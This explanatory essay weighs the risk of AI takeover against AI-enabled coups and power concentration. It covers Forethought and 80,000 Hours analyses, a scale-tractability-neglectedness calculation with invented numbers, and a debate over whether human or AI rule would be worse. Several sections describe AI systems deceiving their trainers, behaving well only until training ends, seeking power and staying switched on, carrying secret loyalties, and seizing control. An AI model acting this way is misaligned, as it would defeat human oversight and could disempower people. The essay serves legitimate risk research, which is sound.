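# Comparing the risk of AI takeover with the risk of concentrated corporate and state power

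## The two risks and the claim that they are comparable

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how a given sum of money or a career can do the most good. Many of them first focused on the health of the world's poorest people and have since turned to dangers that could damage humanity's whole future, above all those from advanced artificial intelligence.

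80,000 Hours, a careers adviser that grew out of the movement, ranks the world's problems for people deciding what to work on. It judges each problem by three criteria. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem entirely. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours also calls solvability, is how much of the problem extra effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort already goes into the problem. When many people work on a problem, they have usually taken the best opportunities before a newcomer arrives. 80,000 Hours multiplies the three criteria, so a problem that almost nobody works on can outrank a bigger one that many people work on.

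The two problems at the top of the list both concern who will hold power once AI systems outperform people at most work. One is that AI systems could escape human control, and the other is that a few people could use AI systems to escape control by everyone else.

### AI takeover and AI-enabled coups

AI takeover means that misaligned AI systems, those with goals their makers did not intend, gain control and keep it from humans. 80,000 Hours, in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, traces the danger to how developers build these systems. Developers train a modern AI by adjusting the numbers inside it to reinforce output they like, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. They can therefore reward behaviour that looks right but cannot directly reward the motive behind it. A system trained on long, open-ended projects may pick up habits that help with nearly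 any goal, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. A capable enough system may also recognise that it is in training and behave well only until training ends.

In April 2025, Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the Oxford group Forethought, which studies AI's effects on society, compared this story with a second one. Both start with humanity developing superhuman AI. In the takeover story, a misaligned, power-seeking AI seizes power for itself. In the second, a small group controls the AI, and it seizes power for them.

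Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed the second story at length in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power over a country in which AI does work that once needed many human supporters. The AI they have in mind is far more capable than the systems of early 2025. It would be better than top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and cheap enough that a company could run millions or billions of copies by 2030. They argue that such AI might allow even one person to take over an established democracy. They think the danger is much greater if a single project leads the field, but still serious if several are about equally advanced.

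Their case rests on three risk factors, the first of which is loyalty. Even a dictator today needs soldiers to fire, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. Replacing them with AI removes that check. Forethought does not expect slavishly obedient systems to be the default, since anything a government or army buys will draw scrutiny. It is more worried about ordinary pressures. In one scenario, a country facing a hostile rival buys robot soldiers in a hurry, and the makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. In another, managers at an AI company reject extra ethical limits on the system that replaces their senior engineers because the limits would hurt productivity. That system will then follow any legal instruction, including one to give the next model a hidden loyalty.

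Such an allegiance is a secret loyalty, a concealed disposition built into an AI system to serve a particular person or group. The system does its job properly while waiting for a chance to act on that loyalty. A chief executive with no human engineers left could order the AI workforce to build secret loyalties into the next generation of systems. Each generation could then build them into the next, and armies might eventually buy the resulting systems. Researchers have already made crude versions, models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Hadshar notes in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* that the demonstrations so far are basic and easy to detect. Secret loyalties may stay detectable, if only because planting one might require unusual training data that an inspector could spot. But inspectors may not get the access they need, and if one company's AI is far ahead, they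 may not have tools good enough to inspect it.

The remaining factor, exclusive access to the strongest capabilities, does not require AI to be already in use in the army or the ministries. A few executives or officials might keep the best systems to themselves, citing security. They could then develop weapons without human staff who might blow the whistle, or hack the autonomous weapons that a state already fields. They could also use the systems to get very good advice on propaganda and on the weak points of a constitution. Exclusive access also makes the other two factors worse, since a leader with better AI than anyone else can use it to hide loyalties from the people looking for them.

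### Companies and governments

The threat differs a good deal depending on who the plotter is. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group...*, separates three threats: a coup that subverts the existing military, a private group that builds its own armed forces, and an elected leader who uses AI to dismantle checks and balances. The first is open to both companies and heads of state, the second is a route for companies, and the third is a route for heads of state. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a research podcast interview, likewise treats corporate coups as a category with its own problems.

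A head of state already lawfully commands the army and the civil service, and to seize power would mostly need machines that obey even illegal orders. A company leader commands no army but has access to the models before anyone else and can alter them, which is why Forethought regards secret loyalties as chiefly a danger from inside AI projects. Closer government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for a company to seize power, but 80,000 Hours warns that it might make it easier for government officials to do so. The two routes could also merge if a government combined the country's AI development into a single project and put one person in charge.

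### Slower routes

Most people could also gradually lose power without a coup. Hadshar writes for 80,000 Hours that two other forces might cause this on their own or, more plausibly, make a deliberate seizure of power easier.

One way AI could concentrate power is through wealth. Governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because citizens work and pay taxes. If AI companies came to supply most of the revenue, governments would lose that reason, and elections might not make up for it. At the extreme, one country or company might outgrow the rest of the world combined. That would be hard, because it would have to start with more than half of the world's output, give up gains from trade, and stop its technology from leaking out. No country today produces more than a quarter of world output, and no company produces as much as 1%.

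The other force is the loss of the public's ability to understand events. Developers might keep their work secret, or events might move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. People might come to rely on AI advisers that are biased, by design or by accident, towards the companies that made them. Hadshar suspects that this loss matters a great deal and has an early point of no return. But in *New 80k problem profile*, the post that announced the article, Hadshar reports finding surprisingly little analysis of how it would happen in practice.

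Humans could also lose power gradually, without any AI or group of people seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Once AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms and governments that keep humans in charge lose ground to those that do not. People also cannot easily use one system to correct another. Voters might try to protect jobs, for instance, but the companies gaining from automation could use their growing wealth to sway policy and public opinion.

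Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version, in which people stay rich but steadily lose influence over the economy's direction, and a harsher one, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs. Either outcome could be permanent. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, observes that the gradual accounts differ in emphasis but all assume that AI development continues uninterrupted while humans lose influence. That assumption is open to challenge, because if development stalled midway, people would have more time to notice the change and resist it.

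Gradual disempowerment overlaps with the concentration of power in human hands, but it can end with no human in charge. 80,000 Hours lists it separately, among its "emerging priorities".

### Davidson's claim

Davidson claims that AI-enabled coups are comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected. If both claims are true, and the two problems are about equally tractable, an additional person or dollar would do more good if directed at preventing coups. Davidson adds that the case for working on coups stays strong even if a human takeover would be only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people work on preventing one.

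People usually describe AI takeover as a loss of control over the whole world, while a coup takes one country, so the two are comparable in scale only if the coup leads to something larger and lasting. Forethought describes how that could happen. Rapid AI progress might give one country extreme dominance over all the others, so that whoever seized that country could go on to control the rest, and might use AI to hold on indefinitely. Each step is plausible but uncertain. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for the full outcome: AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, the group must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A successful coup in a middling country might meet only the first condition. 80,000 Hours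 has the same reservation, pointing out that even the most powerful government today doesn't make all the important decisions, and that there might be a long path from capturing one institution to making them all.

Even so, opinion in the field has moved toward Davidson's view. A grantmaking team member at Coefficient Giving, a large funder (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), replied to *New 80k problem profile* that the risk from concentrated power seemed at least as great as that of AI takeover, and doubted whether the community's historical focus on misalignment had held up. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, reports a similar shift among people who give great weight to the far future. The shift may be a response to real changes, such as better prospects for alignment and worries about how the United States is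 governed. It may also have social causes, and Hutchinson is unsure how far to follow it.

### What 80,000 Hours advises

Starting in 2016, 80,000 Hours ranked risks from AI first, but it mainly meant the risk that AI would develop goals at odds with human interests. In June 2025 it added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) went further than Davidson in one respect, suggesting that, given how neglected power grabs are, it might be even more important for people to consider working on them than on AI takeover. It also said the problem might turn out to be less pressing as more people looked into it.

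As of August 2026, 80,000 Hours takes a slightly more conservative position. It ranks loss of control of advanced AI first, AI-enabled concentration of power second and engineered pandemics third. It calls the three "nearly tied" and says it is pretty sure that the exact order is wrong in at least some ways.

80,000 Hours gives power concentration its highest recommendation, "among the most pressing problems in the world", but advises most readers to bear the risk in mind and not to work on it directly. It makes an exception for anyone well placed to help, for whom it says the work is "pretty likely to be your best option". The field is young and has few jobs, and clumsy efforts could backfire. Publicising how a small group might seize power could give ideas to someone who wants to, or start a scramble among people who each fear that a rival will move first. So the high rank means that a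 few suitable people could do a lot of good, which is a weaker claim than saying that many more people should work on the problem.

The verdict is also not independent support for Davidson's claim. Hadshar wrote the 80,000 Hours article and co-wrote the Forethought report, Davidson helped with the article, and 80,000 Hours names Forethought and Coefficient Giving among the advisers whose research it mainly draws on. Agreement among these groups therefore partly reflects the views of the same people.

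### One risk or two

Some people in the field would reject the comparison. Hadshar reports in *New 80k problem profile* that they see human takeover and AI takeover as two forms of power concentration, and has heard two complaints about separating them. The first is that most real scenarios would involve both people and AI systems seeking power, so nobody could easily tell at the time which kind of takeover was happening. The second is that even if it later became clear who had won, it might not matter much, since most of the value of the future would be lost either way. The second complaint is a contested moral judgement. 80,000 Hours concedes that there is no clear line between the two problems but keeps them apart, partly because some of the dynamics are specific to human actors.

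The distinction seems useful for someone choosing what to work on. A rule that military AI must refuse a president's unlawful orders would constrain the president but do little about a system that no longer follows orders. Other measures, such as auditing models for hidden goals, would help against both risks.

The two risks are hardest to distinguish in a case that Forethought raises. A leader might stage a coup using AI that is hiding its misalignment. The coup could succeed for a time, with the leader apparently in command, until the AI systems took power for themselves. Anyone estimating the probability of each risk has to decide which one to count this case under, and the choice changes both estimates.

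## Formal theory: what the three criteria measure

Davidson thinks AI-enabled coups are about as important as AI takeover and much more neglected. To use this comparison, a donor needs a way to weigh importance against neglectedness. The method 80,000 Hours uses took several years to develop.

Holden Karnofsky worked out an informal version around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the part of the charity evaluator GiveWell that later became Open Philanthropy. *ITN framework*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, follows the idea through several of Karnofsky's blog posts. (The initials stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness.)

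The mathematics came from Owen Cotton-Barratt, who in 2014 was studying how much to spend on research, such as work on nuclear fusion, when nobody knows how hard the problem is. *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) collects the resulting essays, one of which connects his formulas to the three factors. He suggested that working on a cause is in some ways like working on a single problem of unknown difficulty. 80,000 Hours published its own version in 2016. A year later, in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, 80,000 Hours (2017) replaced its qualitative rating of solvability with an estimate of the share of a problem people could expect to solve by doubling the resources devoted to it.

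### Three ratios

Each criterion is now a ratio:

- Scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three criteria cancels out "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources", leaving the good done per extra dollar, which is what a donor wants to know. Someone choosing a career can use a year of work instead of a dollar.

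Neglectedness is one divided by current spending. An extra dollar increases spending by 1% if current spending is $100, but by 0.0001% if it is $1 million.

So far this is bookkeeping, true of any problem whatever. It becomes a useful guide with a further assumption, that returns to spending are logarithmic: each doubling of the money solves about the same share of the problem. Write *W* for the money already spent, and suppose that the share of the problem solved is *a* × log *W*, plus a constant. The slope of that curve is *a* ÷ *W*, so the next dollar solves *a* ÷ *W* of the problem. Multiplying by scale gives

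marginal value = scale × tractability ÷ resources already spent

where tractability is *a*. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, derive the same constant. A doubling solves about 0.69 × *a*, because 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, but that factor is the same for every problem and drops out of any comparison.

80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* explains the division by spending with an example. If one problem receives $1 billion a year and another $10 billion, doubling spending on the second costs ten times as much but produces the same proportional progress.

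In practice, 80,000 Hours scores each criterion, with two points standing for a factor of ten, and adds up the scores. Its *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* advises taking the totals with "a lot of salt". The organisation is reasonably confident that one problem is the better choice when the gap is four points, a hundredfold difference. It treats a gap of three points (roughly thirtyfold) or less as a close call.

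### Where the problem ends

As an invented example, suppose AI takeover has a scale of 20 and receives $500 million, while power concentration has a scale of 5 and receives $25 million, and the two are equally tractable. Scale divided by spending, in millions, is 0.04 for AI takeover and 0.2 for power concentration. The next dollar does five times as much good on power concentration, even though that problem is only a quarter of the size. Power concentration leads by 1.4 points on the 80,000 Hours scale, which is a close call.

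Suppose someone objects that the $25 million leaves out general spending on democratic institutions, which should count because courts, election monitors and newspapers all make a coup harder. If that spending comes to $5 billion (another invented number), the figure for power concentration drops from 0.2 to about 0.001, and AI takeover ranks higher by 40 to 1. The ranking has reversed because someone defined the problem more broadly, although neither the world nor anyone's opinion about either danger has changed.

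A good reply is that tractability should not have stayed the same. Doubling $25 million takes another $25 million, while doubling the wider total takes another $5 billion, which ought to solve a great deal more. 80,000 Hours usually counts only "direct effort", by people consciously working on the problem, and compensates by lowering solvability when others are doing most of the work. In its example of ageing, few institutes study the causes directly, but 80,000 Hours thinks that most progress probably comes from biomedical research done for other reasons, so doubling the few institutes would speed up progress less than their small number suggests.

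The algebra supports the reply. Tractability is the progress from the next dollar, multiplied by the amount of spending counted. If that amount rises 200-fold, tractability must too, and the answer doesn't change.

Counting only the $25 million of dedicated spending doesn't remove the difficulty, because one must still judge how much general work on democracy already does about AI-enabled coups. In the invented example, the result depends on a fraction so small that it is hard to see how anyone could measure it. If a general dollar does 2% as much against the problem as a dedicated one, then $5 billion of general spending is worth $100 million of dedicated spending. The effective total becomes $125 million, and the two problems tie. At 3%, AI takeover is ahead.

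It is also unclear which work counts as addressing AI takeover. Companies have commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions, and some of that work may also make a takeover less likely. If $4.5 billion of it counted (again an invented sum), AI takeover's lead over the broadly defined version of power concentration would be only 4 to 1, the ratio of their scales.

An assessment should use the same problem boundary for scale as for spending. General spending on democracy guards against many things besides AI-enabled coups, so anyone who counts all of that money should also include those other threats in the problem's scale. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to outrank broad ones, as malaria outranks global health, and that a motivated person could exploit this. In an extreme case, a single poor person whom no charity has reached would count as a completely neglected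 problem, though helping that person does no more good than helping the neighbours. To guard against such cases, 80,000 Hours assumes that any problem receives at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

### The shape of the returns

Dividing by spending depends on logarithmic returns, for which Cotton-Barratt gave a theoretical argument and some evidence. Suppose a field has many separate questions whose difficulty varies enormously. About as many cost between $1 million and $10 million to answer as cost between $10 million and $100 million, and the harder ones are no more valuable on average. If researchers start with the easiest, each tier costs ten times as much as the one before and yields about the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt found that other plausible ways of choosing what to work on give similar returns.

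As evidence, Cotton-Barratt noted that the United States has approved new drugs at a roughly steady rate while research spending has grown exponentially. That is the pattern to expect if each doubling of resources produces the same amount of progress.

Cotton-Barratt also said that the approximation fails when one discovery dwarfs the rest, and that it is least reliable at the beginning and end of a field. He cited a paper by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of the total in young ones. Cotton-Barratt was unsure how well such counts track progress, but work on AI-enabled power concentration is very young, and a different curve would matter a lot. The table applies three curves to the narrow version of the invented example, assuming that each curve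 has the same constant for both problems.

| Returns to spending | Value of the next dollar | Which problem wins |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Proportional to scale ÷ spending | Power concentration, 5 to 1 |
| Square root | Proportional to scale ÷ √spending | Power concentration, 1.1 to 1 |
| Linear | Proportional to scale alone | AI takeover, 4 to 1 |

When returns are linear, neglectedness doesn't affect the value of additional work. MacAskill and colleagues add that tractability, as usually defined, then rises as more people join in, even though the work has become no easier. They suggest replacing neglectedness with "leverage", the progress the next dollar would make divided by the average progress per dollar in solving the whole problem. If solving a problem would take $10 billion, and the next dollar would solve five ten-billionths of it, leverage is 5. With linear returns, leverage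 is 1 however many people are already at work. The suggestion is sound but hard to use for these two dangers, since nobody knows the full cost of solving either.

Returns can also increase as more people join a field. 80,000 Hours thinks diminishing returns are normal for broad areas but allows for exceptions when fewer than about 100 people work on an issue. In a field that small, a newcomer may contribute more because there are already others to work with.

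Partial progress on some problems is worth almost nothing, just as a half-developed vaccine protects nobody. If superhuman AI has to be aligned almost perfectly to be safe, preventing AI takeover is one of these problems, and it would be wrong to say that the early money did the most good. Cotton-Barratt answers this by pointing to our uncertainty about how much a solution would cost. If it might cost anything from $10 million to $10 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely, then each doubling of spending has about the same chance of being the one that succeeds. Expected returns are therefore logarithmic, even though the actual benefit will arrive all at once. 80,000 Hours reasons in the same way when it gives a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same score as certainly solving a tenth of it.

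The answer holds only while we don't know how much money a solution needs. When COVID-19 appeared, everyone could see that increasing funding from $1 million to $2 million would not develop a vaccine and get it to billions of people, but that increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion might. If researchers learned that alignment would take several billion dollars, the money already spent would be a reason to add more. Progress against power concentration looks more gradual because there are several routes to block and blocking each one helps a little, although a plotter needs only one open route.

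Neglectedness also depends on which spending is counted. Malaria nets wear out after about two years, so the relevant figure for nets is two years of donor spending. A malaria vaccine has to be invented only once, so 80,000 Hours would count all research spending to date. The two AI dangers seem closer to the vaccine, because all the work done before the danger arrives matters, including work that nobody has paid for yet. Suppose that by then power concentration will have received $1 billion and AI takeover $10 billion. The lead of 5 to 1 in the invented example would shrink to 2.5 to 1. If governments are likely to take up a problem as soon as they notice it, the problem is less neglected than it looks from this year's budgets.

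### How much tractability can vary

The example held tractability equal, which is a simplification. The size of the possible error depends on how much tractability varies. 80,000 Hours' scoring tables let it vary by four orders of magnitude, compared with eight for scale and six for neglectedness. Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, argues that the true range for tractability is narrower still.

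The baseline here is a problem that has a 10% chance of being solved if its resources double. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10%. Kwa thinks humanity could do better than that even on very hard problems, such as starting a colony on Mars. A single doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but such problems are rare. Most problems that people seriously consider should therefore be within a factor of ten of the baseline.

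This helps counter the claim that a problem is hopeless, but a hundredfold range is wide. The 5 to 1 lead in the example would disappear if AI takeover were five times more tractable.

Kwa also assumes that a doubling applies to most of the effort going into a problem. If courts and newspapers do so much of the work against coups that doubling the dedicated $25 million raises total effort by only half a percent, the doubling solves about 1/140 of the share of the problem that it would solve if there were no other work. Someone who counts only direct effort therefore cannot also assume that tractability will stay within Kwa's limits.

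If used carelessly, the hundredfold range for tractability can make a problem look more pressing just because its goal is vaguer. For example, someone could widen the goal from preventing AI-enabled coups to keeping power fairly shared for the rest of history. That might increase the scale a thousandfold, but spending would stay the same because nobody knows how to work on the extra part. If tractability can fall by at most a factor of a hundred, the problem would look at least ten times more pressing, although the next dollar would pay for exactly the same work.

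Kwa makes exceptions for problems that may be impossible and for those with no plan of attack, such as teleportation. A commenter on the post wondered whether alignment might be an exception, quoting the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, which saw no promising angle on the core of the problem. If the institute was right, AI takeover could be far less tractable than the rule allows. Another commenter noted that money may be hard to use on an extremely neglected problem. They had looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and found no organisation to give to. Power concentration may partly share this difficulty, since few jobs exist in the field.

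### Neglected solutions

80,000 Hours gives the mass immunisation of children, which the Gates Foundation and many governments already support, as an example of something that is not neglected. But immunisation is a solution to the problem of disease, which suggests changing the method to ask how neglected a particular solution is. Preserving democracy is a crowded field, but perhaps hardly anyone in it is working out how a military AI should respond to an unlawful order. A problem with a large total budget can therefore still contain excellent opportunities.

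The change avoids the dispute over the $5 billion because a specific solution has a clearer boundary. But its benefit is limited because scale has to shrink along with spending. Suppose that $2 million goes into detecting secret loyalties in AI models, and that perfect detection would remove a tenth of the danger of power concentration. Detection then has a scale of 0.5, and dividing by 2 gives 0.25, only slightly above the 0.2 for power concentration as a whole.

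People may also be ignoring a solution for good reason. In a crowded field, someone has often tried the obvious ideas and given up on them. 80,000 Hours says the same about whole problems, where neglect is a good sign only if others are staying away for bad reasons, such as caring less about future generations. Solutions also go out of date, so judging by solution suits donors better than it suits most of 80,000 Hours' readers. A grant lasting a year or two can sensibly go to one method, but a student planning the next twenty years needs a broader target.

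### Estimating the good directly

Since the units cancel, anyone who can fill in all three ratios already knows how much good the next dollar does. One could instead estimate that directly, as health economists do when they compare treatments by the years of healthy life each buys per dollar. A direct estimate does not require measuring the whole problem or counting everyone working on it, so nobody has to decide where the problem ends. It also does not depend on diminishing returns. On this view, the three criteria help decide what to investigate, but scoring them cannot replace the investigation.

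80,000 Hours accepts direct estimates where the data exist, but replies that they often don't. It says such estimates are very hard to make for political advocacy, original research, and fields where nobody has yet found or properly studied an intervention. Most work against AI takeover and power concentration is of these kinds. People may also find it easier to imagine what doubling a field's resources would achieve than what another $1,000 would.

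That is partly right, but missing data affect the three criteria too. Cotton-Barratt's rough figures for medicine give a well-grounded estimate of tractability. If spending on medical research grows by 3% a year, and research adds six months to healthy life expectancy every decade, then each 3% increase in spending adds about 0.6 months. Neither AI risk has a comparable record, so an estimate of what doubling resources would achieve rests on someone's judgement about which projects could succeed. A direct estimate would need mostly that same judgement. Splitting the estimate into three numbers makes the reasoning easier to criticise, but it adds no evidence and can make an existing opinion look like a measurement.

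80,000 Hours concedes much of this. It says that different assumptions can greatly change the result, and it weighs the scores against other evidence. Used informally, the criteria seem good enough to show that power concentration deserves serious attention. Choosing between it and AI takeover requires comparing specific projects, such as searching models for secret loyalties and testing whether models misbehave when they think nobody is watching. Some projects would help with both problems, and a method that assigns each project to only one problem will undervalue them.

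Averages across a problem also leave out differences between people. If a few unusual individuals make most of the progress, it matters a lot which problem suits a given person, and perhaps we should evaluate each pairing of a person with a problem. 80,000 Hours scores personal fit separately, from zero to four points, which allows up to a hundredfold difference. By its scoring, someone who could lead the world in one field but would be only reasonable in another should count the first as ten times better, which is more than the 5-to-1 lead in the invented example. Fit matters much less for donors, because their money is worth the same as anyone else's.

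### Significance, persistence and contingency

The arithmetic so far has taken scale as given, but scale is the hardest of the three factors to picture when the outcome might last for thousands of years. MacAskill and colleagues divide the scale of any state of affairs, such as a regime, into how much good or harm it does per year (significance), how long it lasts (persistence), and how much of that time is due to a particular event or decision (contingency).

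In symbols, let *T* be how long the state of affairs lasts if the event happens. Let Δ*T* be the extra time due to the event, and Δ*V* the extra value. Then

significance = Δ*V* ÷ Δ*T*

persistence = *T*

contingency = Δ*T* ÷ *T*

and the three multiply to Δ*V*. In the paper's own example, something would be worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive periods. Without the event it exists only in the middle two periods, and with the event it exists in all four. Persistence is 4 and contingency is one half. Significance is 4.5, the average of 1 and 8. The product is 9, exactly what the two added periods contribute.

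The framework gives a way of estimating scale, one of the three criteria. It does not change how the other two, tractability and neglectedness, are assessed, so it would not settle the dispute over the $5 billion. But it would change the comparison in other ways.

Persistence would probably dominate the comparison. If a regime set up by an AI-enabled coup had a 99% chance of lasting ten years and a 1% chance of lasting a million, its expected duration would be about 10,010 years, and 10,000 of those would come from the 1% chance. An ordinary dictatorship, however cruel, would count for very little by comparison, so whether coups match AI takeover in scale would depend almost entirely on the chance of lock-in, a state of affairs that those in control can preserve more or less permanently.

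Contingency matters because a danger may return after it is averted. Suppose a group seizes power and rules for a thousand years, but if it had failed, a rival would have done the same two years later. The first coup makes a difference for only two of the thousand years, so its contingency is 0.002, and foiling that group would achieve very little. Shutting down one misaligned AI system also achieves little if its developers then train another by the same methods. For both problems, work that removes the opportunity for any group or system to seize power is more valuable than work that stops one of them.

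In an alternative version, MacAskill and colleagues treat the probability of an outcome as a separate factor. Cutting the expected length of a bad regime by 1% is then worth as much as cutting its probability by 1%, other things being equal. Someone who thinks only about preventing coups will overlook ways of making them easier to reverse.

However, multiplying separate averages can give a badly wrong result. Suppose two regimes are equally likely, one doing 1 unit of harm a year for ten years and the other 9 units a year for a thousand. The expected harm is 4,505 units. Multiplying average harm per year by average duration gives only 2,525, because the more harmful regime also lasts longer. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this error by defining significance under uncertainty as the expected change in value divided by the expected change in duration.

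In *The basic case for better futures*, a more recent Forethought paper, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) use the original three criteria to compare securing survival, which means avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, with improving the future if humanity survives. They treat the expected value of the future as the chance of survival multiplied by how good the future would be given survival, and they argue that the two aims are of comparable priority. A human takeover that destroyed nearly everything of value would count as a failure to survive, much like AI takeover, while one that left people fairly well off but powerless would count as survival with a poorer future.

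## Moral argument: how bad each outcome would be, and whether one prevents the other

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note from January 2025 that he revised that May, Davidson leaned towards thinking that AI takeover would be the less bad of the two. People often assume the opposite, because they expect a human ruler to share some of our values.

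### Davidson's argument

Davidson first compared an average person with an average AI system, before either had seized power. Evolution favored selfishness in our ancestors whenever they could get away with it, and people still often gain from behaving badly because nobody can watch them all the time or read their thoughts. Developers can watch an AI system throughout its training and reward it for being honest and kind. Davidson thought the systems of early 2025 were already nicer than most people, and he expected later ones to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would. He conceded that developers might increasingly reward superhuman systems by mistake for tricking the people who check their work.

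But the useful comparison is between an AI that seizes power and a person who does, and both are probably worse than the average of their kind. This gap might be larger for AI, because we know much less about what future systems will value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we score values so that higher is better, and that scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for humans, and an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 for AI systems. If only those scoring below −2 seize power, the AI systems that do so average about −3.6 and the humans about −2.4, even though AI systems as a whole have the higher average.

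Davidson gave this argument some weight but thought the cutoff was in the wrong place. Whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for rules than on their ultimate goals, and a person or machine with very good goals but no scruples would also want to be in charge. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the system accept human control, but it would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it decent goals. If accepting human control were completely unrelated to having decent goals, the AI systems that took over in the example would have the same average score as the others, 1.

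He also doubted that AI goals would be alien. He expected AI systems to care about things humans can recognise, and mostly about good ones, because the world divides fairly naturally into concepts that both people and machines learn.

Selection also makes human takeover worse, because someone who would take over the world may well score high on the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Human rulers can be sadistic or vengeful, which gives them reasons to torture people that an AI with alien values would not have. Davidson also expected any AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes, such as mishandling threats from other powerful agents, though a human who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

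It is unclear how strongly an AI-enabled coup would select for such people. Past dictators had to outmanoeuvre and frighten many rivals, but someone who already runs an AI project might need technical foresight more than ruthlessness.

### Whether AI systems would stay nice

Much of the argument depends on extrapolating from today's polite assistants to future systems, and Davidson acknowledged this problem. Developers were running short of internet text and would increasingly train systems on tasks that a computer can score automatically, such as writing software. Those scores reward steady progress and careful use of resources but don't measure kindness. A system trained to have such drives might fill the future with things worthless to people. Davidson still expected some of the training in kindness to last, so that AI rulers would waste large parts of the future but create a lot of value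 in the rest.

Some readers were less hopeful in their comments on *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. One thought Davidson was right if alignment turns out to be easy but wrong if it turns out to be hard, because an AI would then be more likely to take over and would probably have worse values if it did. Another pointed out that systems trained by trial and error often learn the wrong goal, such as identifying rulers instead of tumours. Researchers can usually describe in ordinary terms what a simple system has learned, but the commenter expected the mistaken goals of more complex systems to be harder to recognise, while admitting to knowing of no strong evidence for this.

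Others asked whether an AI would still be nice after it rose to power. Someone replied that if it plays a kind character in every relevant circumstance, that character is its identity. That seems reasonable for everyday use, but nobody can fully test in advance how an AI would behave just after taking over the world.

Experiments with simple games offer a little evidence. In one that a commenter quoted, GPT-3.5 cooperated in about 65% of prisoner's dilemmas and human players in 37%. In another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reliably built cooperative groups in a donation game, while GPT-4o stopped cooperating altogether. These models are long out of date and had nothing to gain or lose.

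According to one comment, extra alignment research makes a difference mainly when developers nearly succeed. An AI that takes over in such a case has probably kept some human values, so the takeovers that more research would prevent may be less bad than the average AI takeover. This matters particularly to people choosing what to work on.

### The case for preferring a human ruler

Almost nobody wants humanity to die out, so a human ruler would probably leave many people alive. They or their descendants might one day regain their freedom, whereas extinction is permanent. An AI with arbitrary goals might kill everyone, without intending any harm, to free up land or energy for something else.

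A LessWrong commenter replied that no human has ever held that much power. Conquerors have needed soldiers and workers, which gave them a reason to treat at least some people well. If Hitler had not needed anyone and could have replaced people with AIs, the commenter argued, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity. The other side answered that, beyond food and safety, people mostly want things from one another, including love, admiration and even fear, and that machines might not satisfy those wants. The commenter thought machines could, since an AI companion might be funnier and friendlier than any human. We can't settle this from history, but a human ruler seems more likely to want people around than an AI with arbitrary goals.

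However, an AI takeover might not kill everyone. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that many of the scenarios people worry about leave humans alive but without power. The AI might go elsewhere and leave them on Earth, or later change its own values and treat them differently. Such a world would resemble one under a human dictator, so much of the case for preferring a human ruler depends on how likely an AI takeover is to cause extinction.

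80,000 Hours gives further reasons why life under concentrated power might be tolerable, though it finds none of them particularly compelling. With a vast AI workforce, a ruler could make most people far better off than the richest are today. Autocrats repress people partly to stay in power, so one whose position was completely secure would have no practical reason to restrict speech or torture dissidents, though they might still do so out of spite or fanaticism. Someone might also take power reluctantly, to stop a race to build unsafe AI, and then try to rule well.

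Some optimists go further and expect secure power to make rulers better. Much of the suffering under past rulers came from greed, fear of rivals and bad information, and a ruler with unlimited wealth and an honest superintelligent adviser would have less of all three. But the ruler would have to want honest advice and keep listening to it, perhaps for centuries.

Generosity would also have to last. In the comments on Hadshar's post *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, one reader suggested that a few slightly altruistic rulers could save everyone else with perhaps a millionth of their wealth. Another replied that most people might live under someone less altruistic. A third cited Norway, which grew rich on oil without becoming much more authoritarian. Norway is an encouraging example, but it is only one case, and it was already a rich democracy when it found the oil. In the interview,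 Hadshar draws a less comforting comparison with rich countries, which already let people in poor countries starve even though preventing it would cost them very little.

### Tyranny and lock-in

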